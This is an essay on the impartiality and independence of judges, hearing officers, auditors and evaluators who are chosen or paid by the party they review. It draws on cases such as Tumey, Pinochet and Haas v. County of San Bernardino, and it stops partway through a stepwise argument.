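# Institutional ties and the impartiality of reviewers chosen by the party they review

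## What impartiality and independence mean, and how a reviewed party can influence its reviewer

Judges, hearing officers, arbitrators, company directors, auditors and safety evaluators all assess someone else's conduct or product, and the party under review often has a say in choosing them. For example, in *Haas v. County of San Bernardino* (2002), the Supreme Court of California described how the county revoked a massage clinic's licence and then hired a local attorney to hear the owner's appeal. The county alone chose and paid her, and its lawyer said at the hearing that he expected to use her again.

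A reviewer, as the term is used here, is anyone who judges, audits, investigates or evaluates the conduct or product of a person, company or public body, which is called the reviewed party. The two may have financial, professional, institutional or personal ties. Courts have argued for centuries about which ties make a judge unfit to hear a case. The same question now comes up for company boards, accounting firms and the outside specialists who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour. In those settings, the reviewed party commonly chooses and pays the reviewer.

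### Two different properties

Impartiality is a state of mind, a readiness to decide on the evidence without favouring a party, while independence is a position free from ties and powers through which a party could influence the decision. The *Commentary Bangalore Principles* (2014), a guide to an international code of conduct for judges, similarly describes impartiality as an attitude towards the issues and parties in a particular case, and independence as a status or relationship to others, especially the executive branch, that rests on objective conditions. In a passage reproduced in the Australian Law Reform Commission's *The Law on Judicial Bias* (2020), the British judge Lady Hale describes impartiality as the way a tribunal approaches its cases, and independence as the framework that secures this approach, both in the members' own minds and in the eyes of the public.

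People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. The same Bangalore commentary elsewhere describes judicial independence as a state of mind as well as a set of arrangements, and Groves (2009), in *The Rule Against Bias*, complains that people often confuse independence with impartiality. A reviewer can hold opinions and still be impartial in law, provided that evidence can still change them. Every reviewer has experience and views, and these are often the reason for the appointment.

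A reviewer can be independent without being impartial. A defendant who insults a judge in open court has no hold over the judge's decision, because he cannot pay, promote or dismiss the judge, but the judge may still resent him. In *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court restated its older rule that a different judge should try such a defendant for contempt. The rule applies whether or not the particular judge holds a grudge, because the average judge in that position might.

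A reviewer can also be impartial without being independent. Sir Edward Coke, a chief justice under James I, held office at the Crown's pleasure, like the other English judges of his day, so he had no protection against the king. By his own account, he still told James to his face that a monarch was unfit to judge a case between himself and a subject. Orth adds in *Did Sir Edward Coke Mean What He Said?* that James thought it treasonable to place the king under the law, as Coke did. Coke's account may flatter him, but a judge can decide without favour to the man who can remove him.

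A judge who is not independent can still be impartial in a particular case, since a stubborn judge may rule against the person who controls his job. This is consistent with the Bangalore commentary, which holds that a judge who is not independent cannot be impartial "on an institutional basis". A litigant cannot know beforehand whether the judge is a stubborn one, so a court whose judges the king can dismiss offers no assurance of impartiality. Outsiders can also inspect a reviewer's contract, salary scale or term of office, but not his state of mind. Rules about reviewers therefore tend to regulate positions, even where people care about the state of mind.

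A reviewer can have a tie to a party without losing independence in a way that matters. Lady Hale's definitions come from *Gillies* (2006), a case about a doctor who sat on a tribunal that heard appeals against a benefits agency's refusals. The doctor also wrote reports for the agency in other cases about the same benefit. Cooper (2007), in *When not to sit*, reports that the House of Lords had no difficulty rejecting the claim that the doctor should have stood aside.

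### Being one's own judge, and choosing the judge

Independence fails most plainly when the reviewer is also the party under review or the accuser. Roman law had a maxim against this, and Coke gave the maxim an early and much-cited English form in Bonham's Case (1610).

Thomas Bonham had a Cambridge doctorate in medicine and practised in London without the required licence from the College of Physicians. The College's censors, who policed the profession, examined him, found him incompetent and fined him 100 shillings. When he carried on practising, they sent him to prison. He sued for false imprisonment and won. In *Dr. Bonham's Case*, his report of the judgment, Coke gave five reasons for reading the College's powers narrowly. The fourth was that the censors could not be judges, ministers and parties at once. They were judges because they passed sentence, ministers because they issued the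 summons, and parties because they received half of the forfeiture.

Coke went further and wrote that the common law would treat as void an Act of Parliament that was "against common right and reason". The legal authority of that remark is doubtful because, as Orth points out, Bonham was challenging his imprisonment and not his fine, so what Coke wrote about the fine was technically an aside. Two later chief justices, Hobart in 1615 and Holt in 1701, agreed that even Parliament could not make a man judge in his own case. Blackstone, the eighteenth-century commentator on English law, accepted that it could if its words were clear enough. Where the words were general, he thought courts should read them so as to avoid that result. The limit on legislatures kept its full force in the United States, where the Supreme Court cited Bonham's Case in *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927) when it struck down an arrangement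 that let a mayor try cases and keep part of the fines.

Choosing one's judge differs from being one's judge, although the objection to both has the same root. The College's censors stood to gain from the fines they imposed, so it was obvious how their interest could affect their decisions. When a party appoints someone else to decide, its interest can affect the decision only through that person. The appointee may share the party's outlook, feel grateful for the appointment or hope for another one, or may decide the case on the evidence, uninfluenced by any of these. The objection to choosing a judge is therefore that it creates a risk of bias, and the size of that risk depends on facts that would be irrelevant if the party were judging itself: whether the other side consented, how many candidates there were, how much the party knew about them, and what it can do to them afterwards.

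In *Caperton*, a coal company's chairman had spent $3 million supporting a candidate for the court that was about to hear the company's appeal. The U.S. Supreme Court majority reasoned that when a man chooses the judge in his own cause without the other parties' consent, fears can arise similar to those about a man judging his own cause. Rotunda (2014), in *Judicial Disqualification in the Aftermath of Caperton*, calls the key phrases of that reasoning incorrect or seriously misleading. The criticism has some merit, since the voters of West Virginia elected the judge and the chairman could only try to persuade them. A sole power to appoint, like San Bernardino County's, is much closer to choosing the judge outright.

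### Six powers over a reviewer

A reviewed party can influence a finding without bribing or threatening anyone. In the San Bernardino case, the Supreme Court of California identified the system of appointment as the problem, though it had no reason to believe that anyone had acted unethically. A reviewed party may hold any of six powers: selecting the reviewer, paying them, rehiring or removing them, setting the scope of the review, granting access to the evidence, and approving publication. Each can change what the public reads, even if every sentence in the report is true.

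A party can influence a review by choosing the reviewer, because competent and honest reviewers disagree. Suppose three of ten reviewers would pass a borderline product. If a lottery assigns the reviewer, the product has a 30% chance of passing. If the maker knows the reviewers' records well enough to pick one of the three, the product passes, even though the reviewer reports honestly. A maker who chose without that knowledge would do no better than the lottery. Courts have taken the power to select seriously in its own right. The *Commentary Bangalore Principles* cites a 1962 decision in which the Supreme Court of Ceylon struck down a law that let the Minister of Justice nominate the judges for a particular case.

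Payment influences a reviewer most directly when the amount depends on the result, as the mayor's did in *Tumey*. A flat fee removes that incentive, but its size determines how many hours the reviewer can spend, and a reviewer with fewer hours will usually find fewer problems. Payment alone is still a poor test of independence. The state pays its own judges, and the Californian court observed that the government must ordinarily pay for a hearing before it takes away someone's licence, since otherwise the right to a hearing would burden the person who needs it.

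A reviewer who wants to be rehired has a reason to resolve close questions in the client's favour, perhaps without noticing, and that reason is stronger if the client can remove the reviewer partway through. The San Bernardino hearing officer at one stage offered to split her bill between the county and the clinic owner. The owner's lawyer replied that his client would not be paying her in the county's future cases. Even with equal payment, only the county could have given her repeat work. Rehiring can also skew the results when no reviewer tries to please the client. If a party keeps the reviewers who happened to be lenient and drops the strict ones, after a few rounds it has a lenient panel, even though every member has been honest.

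The scope of a review determines which question the reviewer answers. A company may ask an investigator whether a manager broke its written policy, and the investigator may truthfully answer no even though the policy itself caused the harm. The report is accurate, but readers who see that an investigation "found no breach" will tend to assume it covered more than the investigator was asked to examine.

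A reviewed party can influence its reviewer by controlling what the reviewer sees. Suppose five of 100 files reveal a defect and the reviewer has time to read 20. A reviewer who picks the 20 at random has about a 68% chance of finding at least one of the five. If the reviewed party picks them, that chance can fall to zero, and the reviewer can still honestly report that none of the files examined showed a defect. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI developer, may see far more than this, but still needs the developer's permission to see it.

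A party with the right to approve publication can influence a review after the work is finished. It can withhold the report, release it after the decision it was meant to inform, or publish a summary without the qualifications. A party that commissions several reviews can also choose among them. With four separate reviews, each with an even chance of a favourable result, it has about a 94% chance of getting at least one favourable review. Reviewers who expect a veto may soften their wording in advance, reasonably believing that a mild published report does more good than a harsh unpublished one.

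A reviewed party's power to pay and rehire its reviewer puts pressure on the reviewer's judgment, which a sufficiently impartial person can resist. Its control over scope, access and publication affects what the reviewer can examine and what gets published, even if the reviewer is perfectly impartial. The reviewer's only defence against that control is to state the limits openly, if the contract allows it.

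The classic legal tests of independence barely cover scope, access and publication. In *Valente* (1985) the Supreme Court of Canada named three essential conditions of judicial independence, which Beaudoin (2015), in *The Valente Case*, lists as security of tenure, financial security and institutional independence in administrative matters that bear directly on the judge's work. Security of tenure concerns removal, and financial security concerns pay. Administrative independence covers, among other things, which judge hears which case, and so limits selection. The powers over scope, access and publication are rarely at issue in court because the court holds them itself. The law and the parties' claims fix the questions, the judge can order people to produce evidence, and the court issues its own reasons. In California even a temporary county hearing officer can have the power to issue subpoenas.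 An auditor or safety evaluator working under contract normally has only the access and freedom to publish that the contract grants, unless a statute adds to them.

### What reviewers decide, and for whom

An adjudicator, meaning a judge or hearing officer, decides a dispute between parties who may never have agreed to the tribunal, and the state enforces the decision. An arbitrator's award is also binding, but its authority comes from the parties' agreement. Two companies that know about an arbitrator's past work for one of them can accept it, and where each side names an arbitrator, the second appointment counterbalances the first.

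Company directors owe their duties to the company and, through it, to the shareholders, but they sometimes have to judge their own colleagues, for instance when the board must decide whether the company should sue its chief executive. Directors take fees from the company and know its managers well, and could hardly do the job otherwise. Since they cannot be independent of the company, their independence has to mean freedom from the particular people under review.

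Auditors and evaluators produce information rather than binding decisions. The people who rely on that information are mostly third parties, such as investors, lenders, regulators and customers. They typically did not choose the reviewer or agree to the terms of the review, and they never see the working papers.

A standard of impartiality that works for one of these roles can fail in another, so courts adjust it to the role. The Australian Law Reform Commission notes that the rule against bias applies to judges, juries, administrative officials and elected officials, but that its content varies between them. *Impartiality and independence*, published by Oxford University Press, summarises an English case in which the Labour group on Amber Valley District Council had come out in favour of a theme park before the council considered the planning application. The judge held that this political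 predisposition was not unfair in itself, and that a challenger would have to show that the councillors had refused to consider the merits. Courts would not tolerate a judge settling on a verdict with party colleagues before a trial, but voters elect councillors partly for their views on what the district should build.

A standard written for judges can be both too weak and too strict when applied to auditors or evaluators. It can be too weak because the law on judges relies on an opponent who is present and able to object. The clinic owner's lawyer questioned the hearing officer about her appointment and put the answers on the record. Lenders who read an audit report and customers who rely on a safety evaluation have no such opportunity, so their silence cannot count as consent. The standard can be too strict because judges can order the parties to produce evidence and so need no dealings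 with them outside the courtroom. An evaluator with no legal power to demand access has to negotiate for it with the company under review. A rule that forbade every such arrangement would keep the evaluator independent but leave it with very little evidence.

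## Which relationships disqualify a decision-maker

Courts in the United States and England mostly ask whether a judge's position created too great a risk of bias, or whether it would lead a reasonable outsider to doubt the judge's impartiality. They spend little time looking for actual bias, since nobody can inspect a judge's state of mind.

### The American tests

The main constitutional test comes from *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927). The U.S. Supreme Court held that a procedure denies due process if it offers "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge" to convict on too little proof, or if it could keep him from holding the balance "nice, clear, and true" between prosecution and defence. During Prohibition, the mayor of North College Hill, Ohio, tried liquor cases from all over the county. He convicted Tumey of possessing liquor, fined him $100 and collected $12 in costs for himself,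 which he would not have received if he had acquitted him. Over about seven months, these fees added $696.35 to the mayor's salary.

Under this test a challenger has to prove the facts that create the temptation, but not that the judge gave in to it. The court accepted that some mayors would ignore the $12. Ohio also argued that Tumey was plainly guilty and had received the minimum fine, but the court dismissed this because even a guilty defendant has a right to an impartial judge. However, the judge's financial interest must be direct, personal and substantial, and the court accepted that some sums might be small enough for the law to disregard. It thought that kinship and personal bias were generally matters for legislatures to regulate.

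The mayor was also responsible for the village's finances, which gave the court a second reason to reverse the conviction. When residents petitioned against the liquor court, he had replied that he would keep it going if the village needed the money. In *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this kind of reason was enough by itself, because responsibility for the budget could tempt a mayor to convict much as a personal fee could. The mayor of Monroeville, also in Ohio, had fined a defendant $50 for each of two traffic offences. He took no personal share, but his court supplied between 37% and 51% of the village's revenue in each year from 1964 to 1968. The defendant could have had a new trial in a higher court, but the justices thought he was entitled to a neutral judge at the first trial.

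In an earlier case, *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), the Court had found that the mayor of Xenia was not disqualified. He was only one of five city commissioners, who shared executive power with a city manager, so his connection to the city's finances was too remote. Justice White, dissenting in *Ward* with one colleague, would not have extended *Tumey*. He was unwilling to assume that mayors would break their oaths often enough to justify a blanket rule, and preferred to look at each case.

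*Aetna Life Insurance Co. v. Lavoie* (1986) concerned a judge whose financial interest came from his own lawsuit. Alabama's supreme court had upheld, by five votes to four, a $3.5 million punitive award against an insurer that refused to pay a hospital bill in full. While the case was pending, Justice Embry, who wrote the opinion, had sued two other insurers for refusing claims in bad faith, and he later received $30,000 to settle one of the suits. The U.S. Supreme Court held that general hostility to insurers, if he had any, did not make his participation unconstitutional, but that his lawsuit did, because his opinion immediately strengthened his legal claim and raised its settlement value.

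A challenger has a harder task when the decision-maker has no financial stake. *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) concerned a Wisconsin medical board that investigated a doctor and then planned to decide whether to suspend his licence. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously allowed this, holding that the doctor had to overcome "a presumption of honesty and integrity in those serving as adjudicators". He had to show that, given ordinary human psychology, combining the two jobs created such a high risk of bias or prejudgment that due process required a ban. The court said experience had shown the risk to be too high when an adjudicator has a financial interest in the outcome or has been the target of personal abuse from a party. The Supreme Court of California later concluded from the decision that the presumption does not protect an adjudicator with a financial stake.

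Congress set a broader standard for federal judges. Under section 455 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, a judge must withdraw from any proceeding in which the judge's "impartiality might reasonably be questioned". A challenger needs only reasonable grounds for doubt, which can come from any kind of tie. The section also lists ties that disqualify automatically, including earlier work as a lawyer in the same matter and a financial interest in a party, however small.

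The general standard can disqualify a judge who did not know about the tie. In *Liljeberg* (1988), as the Supreme Court of California recounts, the U.S. Supreme Court vacated a decision by a judge who sat on the board of trustees of a university with a financial interest in the case. The judge had not been conscious of that interest when he ruled.

### The English tests

English law automatically disqualifies a judge who is a party to the case or has a financial or proprietary interest in its outcome, and the challenger has to prove only the interest. A second test covers everything else, and English courts changed its wording twice in about a decade.

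In *R v Gough* (1993), a juror turned out to be a neighbour of the defendant's brother. She swore that this had not influenced her, and nobody disputed it. Courts had previously used two rival tests, one based on a real danger of bias and the other on whether a reasonable person would suspect it. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, chose "real danger" and let the conviction stand. Critics objected that under this test judges decided the question from their own point of view, when the purpose was partly to reassure the public.

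The present test for apparent bias comes from the House of Lords' decision in *Porter v Magill* (2001), which involved a complaint about an auditor. The Audit Commission, a public body, had appointed John Magill to audit Westminster City Council, whose Conservative leaders were selling council homes in marginal wards to people they expected to vote Conservative. Magill certified that three councillors and three officers had caused a loss of about £31 million through wilful misconduct. During the investigation, he had held a press conference about his provisional findings. Dame Shirley Porter, the council's leader, argued that this showed apparent bias.

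Lord Hope held that a court should ask whether "the fair-minded and informed observer", once aware of the facts, "would conclude that there was a real possibility that the tribunal was biased". With this test, England moved to the approach that Scottish courts already used, as the House of Lords later noted in *Davidson v Scottish Ministers*. According to Mondaq's *The Westminster District Audit Case Generally Applicable Legal Principles*, Lord Hope called the press conference an error of judgment but found no apparent bias in it.

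The observer is a fictional person, and much depends on what judges assume she knows. In the House of Lords case *Helow v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2008), Lord Hope described an unusually patient observer. She reserves judgment until she understands both sides, reads an article as well as its headline, and puts what she has read in context. She is neither complacent nor unduly suspicious, and she adopts the complainant's assumptions only if the facts support them.

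### How much a challenger must prove

The tests can lead to different results on the same facts. Suppose a judge owns $200 of shares in a bank worth $1 billion, and the bank is defending a claim for $1 million. If the bank loses, the judge's share of the loss is about 20 cents. A federal judge must still withdraw, because the statute disqualifies a judge who has any financial interest in a party. In England the judge is also disqualified automatically, unless the court treats the holding as too trivial to count. A constitutional challenge to a state judge would almost certainly fail, because 20 cents is too little to tempt the average judge.

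If the judge owns no shares but is a close friend of the bank's chairman, the challenger can't rely on an automatic rule in either country. A federal court would ask whether the friendship gives reasonable grounds to question the judge's impartiality, and an English court would ask whether the observer would see a real possibility of bias. The American constitutional claim would again be weak, because the Supreme Court in *Tumey* left most personal relationships to legislatures. The Constitution sets a minimum for every American court, and statutes and codes of conduct can be stricter.

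None of these tests requires proof of actual bias. They differ mainly in how serious the risk must be and whose view of it counts.

### Shares and other financial interests

The classic English case on judges' shareholdings is *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852). Dimes had been fighting a canal company in court for years when the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, upheld orders in the company's favour. Dimes then learned that Cottenham owned several thousand pounds' worth of its shares. The House of Lords set aside Cottenham's decision, although Lord Campbell said nobody could suppose the shares had influenced him in the slightest. Dimes gained little, because the House then upheld the lower judge's original orders.

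The Alabama case shows when a financial interest is too uncertain to disqualify a judge. Justice Embry had brought one of his suits on behalf of all state employees insured under the same plan, apparently including every other member of his court. The insurer argued that they should all have withdrawn. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed because no judge had yet certified the group or awarded it any money, and the other Alabama justices could gain only if several further events turned out in their favor.

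A decision-maker can work for a company that helps run a programme and still have no disqualifying interest in decisions made under it. In *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982), which the Supreme Court of California discusses, disputed claims under Medicare, the federal health programme, were decided by employees of the private insurers that administered it under contract. A federal fund paid both the claims and the employees' salaries, so an insurer saved nothing when its employee denied a claim. The U.S. Supreme Court presumed the employees to be impartial. Knowing who employs a decision-maker is not enough to establish a financial interest; one also has to trace who pays under each possible decision.

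### Office in an allied organisation, and mere membership

In November 1998, the law lords ruled by three to two that Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, had no immunity from arrest and extradition to Spain. The human rights organisation Amnesty International had joined the case to argue for extradition. Pinochet's lawyers then learned that Lord Hoffmann, one of the majority, was the unpaid chairman and a director of a charity that Amnesty wholly controlled. Statewatch's *UK* describes his vote as decisive. The Independent reported that nobody alleged he was actually biased, but a new panel still set the ruling aside.

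Hoffmann had no money at stake, so the automatic rule, as judges had applied it until then, did not cover him. In *Regina v. Bow Street Metropolitan Stipendiary Magistrate, Ex parte Pinochet Ugarte* (1999), the House of Lords extended the rule to a judge whose decision would promote a cause in which he was involved together with one of the parties. The extension makes sense if the rule's purpose is to stop people judging their own cause, because a campaigner can care about the result of a case at least as much as a small shareholder does.

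The extension is narrower than it might seem. Lady Cosgrove, a Scottish judge, refused a petition from Fatima Helow, a Palestinian asylum seeker who had links to the Palestine Liberation Organisation and had helped with a criminal complaint in Belgium against the Israeli prime minister, Ariel Sharon. After the ruling, Helow's lawyers found online that Cosgrove belonged to the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists. She had welcomed guests to the first meeting of its Scottish branch in 1997. The association's quarterly journal had published fiercely pro-Israeli articles, some by its president.

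The House of Lords rejected the challenge. The *Pinochet* rule did not apply because the association had no part in Helow's case and may not have known that it existed. The remaining question was whether a fair-minded observer would see a real possibility of bias. The law lords agreed that a judge who had personally expressed the president's views could not have heard the petition, but there was no evidence that Cosgrove held those views or had read the articles. The association's published aims were unobjectionable, its members were known to disagree about Israel, and Helow's lawyers had selected the most partisan material from ten years of the association's magazine.

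Lord Walker agreed with the result, though less readily than his colleagues. Lord Hope had compared the journal to a newspaper that a judge takes regularly without endorsing everything in it. Walker pointed out that Cosgrove had played a visible part in the branch's first meeting, which goes beyond subscribing. He also thought an observer who relied on the judicial oath to settle every doubt would be close to complacent. His reservations seem right, because the decision is easier to defend on the lack of evidence about Cosgrove's own views than on the idea that joining an association reveals nothing about a person.

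### Earlier involvement in the same matter

Terrance Williams was awaiting execution in Pennsylvania for a murder committed in 1984. Ronald Castille, then Philadelphia's district attorney, had approved seeking the death penalty. Almost 30 years later, a lower court threw out the sentence after finding that the trial prosecutor had suppressed evidence. The state appealed to Pennsylvania's supreme court, where Castille was now chief justice. He refused to withdraw from the case and joined his colleagues in reinstating the sentence.

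In *Williams v. Pennsylvania*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2016) held that a judge may not sit if he earlier had significant, personal involvement as a prosecutor in a critical decision in the defendant's case. Pennsylvania's chief justice had helped to direct the prosecution and might have been reluctant to find fault with it. His court had ruled unanimously, so his vote did not change the result, but the U.S. Supreme Court still ordered a new hearing. He may have influenced the other judges during their deliberations, and outsiders cannot find out whether he did.

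The Wisconsin medical board had also dealt with its case before, and much more recently, yet the U.S. Supreme Court let it continue. The board had found only probable cause, a lower standard than it would apply at the final hearing. Judges do something similar when they issue an arrest warrant and later try the suspect. The doctor's lawyer had attended the investigative hearings and knew what evidence the board had heard. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Murchison* (1955), by contrast, a judge had questioned witnesses in secret, charged them with contempt over their answers and then convicted them himself. He could rely on his memory of the secret session, which the defence had no effective way to test.

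Earlier involvement can disqualify a decision-maker even if it concerned a law rather than a person. In *Davidson*, Lord Hardie was one of the judges who refused a prisoner's request for a court order against the Scottish ministers. As a government minister, Hardie had helped take the relevant legislation through Parliament and had told members that it restricted such orders. The House of Lords found apparent bias because he was ruling on whether his own advice to Parliament had been correct. Expressing an opinion about the law does not normally disqualify a decision-maker. *Withrow* relied on an older case in which members of the Federal Trade Commission were allowed to judge a pricing system that some of them had already called illegal. The companies were still free to produce evidence and change the members' minds.

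### Friends and colleagues

In January 2004, Justice Antonin Scalia flew to Louisiana on Vice President Dick Cheney's government plane to hunt ducks with him and several other people. Three weeks earlier, the Supreme Court had agreed to hear a case about whether Cheney had to release information on an energy policy group he chaired. The Sierra Club, an environmental organisation on the other side, asked Scalia to withdraw. The court's custom left the decision to him, and he refused in a published memorandum.

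Scalia accepted that a judge must withdraw when a friend's personal fortune or freedom is at stake, but argued that friendship does not require this when the case concerns the friend's official actions, however important they are to the friend's career. The suit named Cheney because of his office and sought nothing from him personally. Scalia wrote that the two men had not hunted from the same blind or discussed the case, and that the flight had saved him no money because he had bought a return ticket. He also noted that earlier justices had played poker or gone skiing with presidents and cabinet members.

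Scalia's distinction is useful, but it depends on being able to separate officials from their offices. A ruling that exposes a minister's conduct can end the minister's career even if the minister pays no damages. The history of friendships between justices and politicians shows that people tolerated them, but that is weak evidence that the friendships had no influence. His better point may be that disqualifying judges for general social ties to senior officials would affect a very large number of government cases in a capital city where most senior people know each other.

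English judges have been stricter about one kind of professional relationship. In *Lawal v Northern Spirit* (2003), the House of Lords considered barristers who sat as part-time judges in the Employment Appeal Tribunal and also argued cases there, where they could appear before lay members they had sat with. The law lords thought that lay members would have learned to trust a barrister's guidance on the law and might unconsciously keep trusting it when he appeared as an advocate. They decided that the practice should stop, although nobody had alleged actual bias. Scalia and Cheney were probably closer than most barristers and lay members, but the lay members had to assess the soundness of the barrister's legal arguments, which was the very thing they had learned to trust.

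### Disclosure, waiver and necessity

A party can object only to ties it knows about. The Independent reported that after the *Pinochet* decision, the Lord Chancellor wrote to the senior law lord to stress that judges must disclose any links with the parties. The court had proposed Lord Woolf for the rehearing, but he withdrew after Pinochet's lawyers objected to a link he had. Replacing a judge before a hearing is much easier than repeating the hearing, so early disclosure helps even if the tie turns out to be harmless.

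After a decision-maker discloses a tie, the parties can agree to continue. *Locabail* (1999), an English appeal about several challenged judges, confirmed that a party may waive the right to object, according to Maitland Chambers' *Locabail (UK) Ltd v Bayfield Properties Ltd*. A party who knows about a tie but complains only after losing will usually have waived that right. In American federal courts, the parties may waive an objection based on appearances if the judge has first disclosed the facts on the record. They may not waive ties that disqualify a judge automatically, such as shares in a party, partly because lawyers may be afraid to refuse a judge who plainly wants to keep the case.

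*Locabail* also says that a tie the judge did not know about cannot have influenced the decision and normally creates no appearance of bias. In *Gough*, for example, the juror had not recognised the defendant's brother during the trial. The American decision in *Liljeberg* is stricter, probably because a judge's claim to have forgotten a tie is hard to check and an outsider may reasonably disbelieve it.

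When every available judge has the same interest, the rule of necessity allows a judge to sit despite the tie, because otherwise nobody could decide the case. In *United States v. Will* (1980), federal judges sued over laws that had cancelled increases in judicial pay. Every federal judge had a stake in the outcome, including the justices of the Supreme Court, who heard the case anyway. The rule also applied in *Dimes*, where an appeal to the House of Lords required the Lord Chancellor's signature. His shares did not invalidate the signature, since no one else could give it.

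The rule applies only if there is no substitute. San Bernardino County could not have relied on it to defend its hearing officer, because California maintains a state office that supplies such officers. In his memorandum, Scalia made a related argument against the idea that a Supreme Court justice should withdraw whenever in doubt. When a justice withdraws, nobody takes the seat, and the remaining eight may split evenly and leave the legal question unresolved. This argument supports tolerating weak ties on that court, but it has little force where a replacement is available.

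### Should appearances be enough?

Tests based on appearances are justified for two main reasons. First, people need to be able to trust courts, and a judge's undisclosed tie damages that trust whatever its real effect. Lord Hope, who helped to decide *Pinochet*, found the facts "rather shocking" and wrote that Hoffmann had brought the system into disrepute, in words the Law Gazette later quoted. Second, as a practical matter, judges can't reliably report their own bias. Lord Mance explained in *Helow* that an English court may receive a judge's statement about what he or she knew at the time, but disregards what the judge says about how that knowledge affected him or her. The judge may be sincere and still be wrong, because people are poor at recognizing their own unconscious preferences. Looking at the relationship instead also lets a court disqualify a colleague without alleging dishonesty.

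Critics reply that these tests invite tactical challenges. A litigant who dislikes a judge, or has just lost, can easily search for the judge's associations and old speeches. Helow's lawyers began their research after Cosgrove had ruled, and never criticised the reasoning of her decision. Even an unsuccessful challenge takes up time, and a judge may withdraw to avoid the argument, so a challenger can remove a judge without good grounds. Pinochet's objection also came after he had lost, but it was sound. Late discovery is suspicious only when the challenger could have found the tie earlier.

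A more serious worry is that disqualification would exclude knowledgeable people. Practising physicians sat on Wisconsin's medical board because they understood medicine, but belonging to the profession also meant they might know the doctors whose cases they heard. Similarly, Cooper notes that members of specialist tribunals may increasingly appear as witnesses or representatives before colleagues with whom they have sat elsewhere. If every professional acquaintance were disqualifying, small fields would have to use outsiders who know less or people whose ties are better hidden. This is a reason to tolerate ordinary contact within a profession, but a much weaker reason to tolerate a financial stake in the result, because owning shares in a canal company does not give anyone expertise in canal law.

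Groves calls the observer a fiction. In *Helow*, the observer studied the contents lists of a legal association's journal and considered how widely the association's members disagreed, which few members of the public would do. If the observer knows everything a judge knows, the test risks returning to the judges' own point of view, which was the complaint about *Gough*, but if she knows only the headlines, any well-publicised accusation could remove a judge. Courts have to choose a level of knowledge between these, and the outcome in close cases depends heavily on that choice.

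On balance, the case for judging by appearances is strong where the tie is easy to verify and the judge is easy to replace. Fixed rules about money meet both conditions fairly well, though they remove some judges who have only a few cents at stake. The case is weaker for loose associations, where the parties can argue indefinitely about what an observer would think.

### Size, directness, recency and connection to the decision

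The size of a tie matters relative to the decision-maker's position. In *Tumey*, twelve dollars was enough to disqualify partly because such payments recurred and came to about $100 a month. Monroeville's mayor received nothing personally, but would have struggled to replace more than a third of his village's income.

An interest is more direct when fewer further events must happen before the decision-maker benefits. The mayor of North College Hill needed only to convict a defendant to earn his fee. Justice Embry's opinion strengthened his own lawsuit at once, while his colleagues would have benefited only if a judge certified the group and an award or settlement then included them.

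Old ties, such as a friendship or a former job, generally count for less. Cosgrove had appeared at the branch meeting seven years before she ruled, and nothing suggested that she had been active since. But a person's responsibility for an earlier decision lasts as long as that decision is in dispute. The passage of time did not help Castille, because the decision he had approved three decades earlier was still the reason Williams faced execution.

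How closely the tie relates to the particular decision probably explains more of these cases than any other feature. Hoffmann earned nothing from his charity, but its parent organisation was arguing the appeal in front of him. Scalia had spent a holiday with Cheney, but said the case did not involve his friend's personal interests. A modest tie to the exact question can therefore disqualify a decision-maker, while a closer but more general relationship may not.

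These features are easiest to apply to existing ties. The hearing officer in San Bernardino had never done such work before, and her interest was in future cases that the county might send her.

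## When one side chooses the person who decides

A lawyer chosen by one side to decide a case may hope to be appointed again. Unlike a judge's shares, which anyone can look up, this hope is only an expectation. Courts have had to decide whether it counts as a financial interest, and how much it matters that only one side can reappoint the lawyer.

### The county hires a hearing officer

San Bernardino County's Board of Supervisors revoked the licence of Theodore Haas's massage clinic after a deputy sheriff reported that a technician there had exposed her breasts and proposed a sexual act. Haas appealed, and a local attorney named Horspool heard the evidence and recommended revocation. The board agreed with Horspool twice, and a trial court set aside both decisions, the first because the board had met without telling Haas, and the second because it had not considered the record of Horspool's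 hearing, which had disappeared.

Someone now had to hear the evidence again. Alan Green, the deputy county counsel presenting the case against Haas, did not want to use Horspool again. He had never met Abby Hyman, but his colleagues recommended her, so he telephoned and hired her. They did not negotiate a fee. Green told her the county would pay the rate his office charged its internal clients for a lawyer's time.

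Haas proposed that the county hire an administrative law judge from a state agency, the Office of Administrative Hearings, or let him hire the hearing officer. The county rejected both proposals. At the hearing, his lawyer, Roger Diamond, asked Hyman to withdraw and offered to pay for a state judge. She refused, but let him ask about her appointment for the record.

Green then volunteered, "The intent is that we will use Ms. Hyman on assignment," if she was interested and a case came up. This fact later decided the case. Diamond asked whether her contract covered only this case, and Green said it was open-ended. Green also thought he had probably told Hyman that the county might need her again, though neither of them could recall it. Whether he had told her earlier hardly mattered, because she was in the room when he stated the county's intent and had not yet ruled.

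The hearing lasted an hour and 45 minutes. Haas did not seriously dispute the deputy's account, but argued that nothing similar had happened at the clinic before and that revocation, the only penalty in the county code, was too harsh. Hyman recommended revocation 47 days later, and the board approved it.

A trial court again set the revocation aside, and the Court of Appeal agreed. It objected to a combination of circumstances: the county alone had chosen, hired and paid Hyman, the lawyer who hired her then argued the case in front of her, and no rule limited whom he could pick. It thought her prospect of another appointment was too "remote, contingent and slight" to disqualify her by itself.

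The Supreme Court of California reached the same result for a different reason. Justice Werdegar, writing for six of the seven justices, said that neither payment nor selection was the problem by itself. The county had violated due process because Hyman could earn further income as a hearing officer only if the county hired her again, and it might prefer officers who had ruled in its favour.

The two explanations lead to different remedies. On the Court of Appeal's reasoning, a county could fix much of what was wrong with its procedure by having an official outside the case make the telephone call and by adopting some criteria for choosing the officer. On the Supreme Court's reasoning, those changes would achieve little as long as the county could still rehire the officers it liked.

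### The argument in five steps

The majority's argument can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. A person with a financial interest in a case may not decide it if the interest would tempt the average person, whether or not it influenced this one.
2. The prospect of future paid work as a hearing officer is an interest of that kind, if getting the work may depend on how the officer rules.
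3. Hyman's future work as a hearing officer depended entirely on the county.
4. A county that is free to choose will tend to rehire officers who rule in its favour.
5. The arrangement would therefore tempt an average person in Hyman's position, and due process forbids it.

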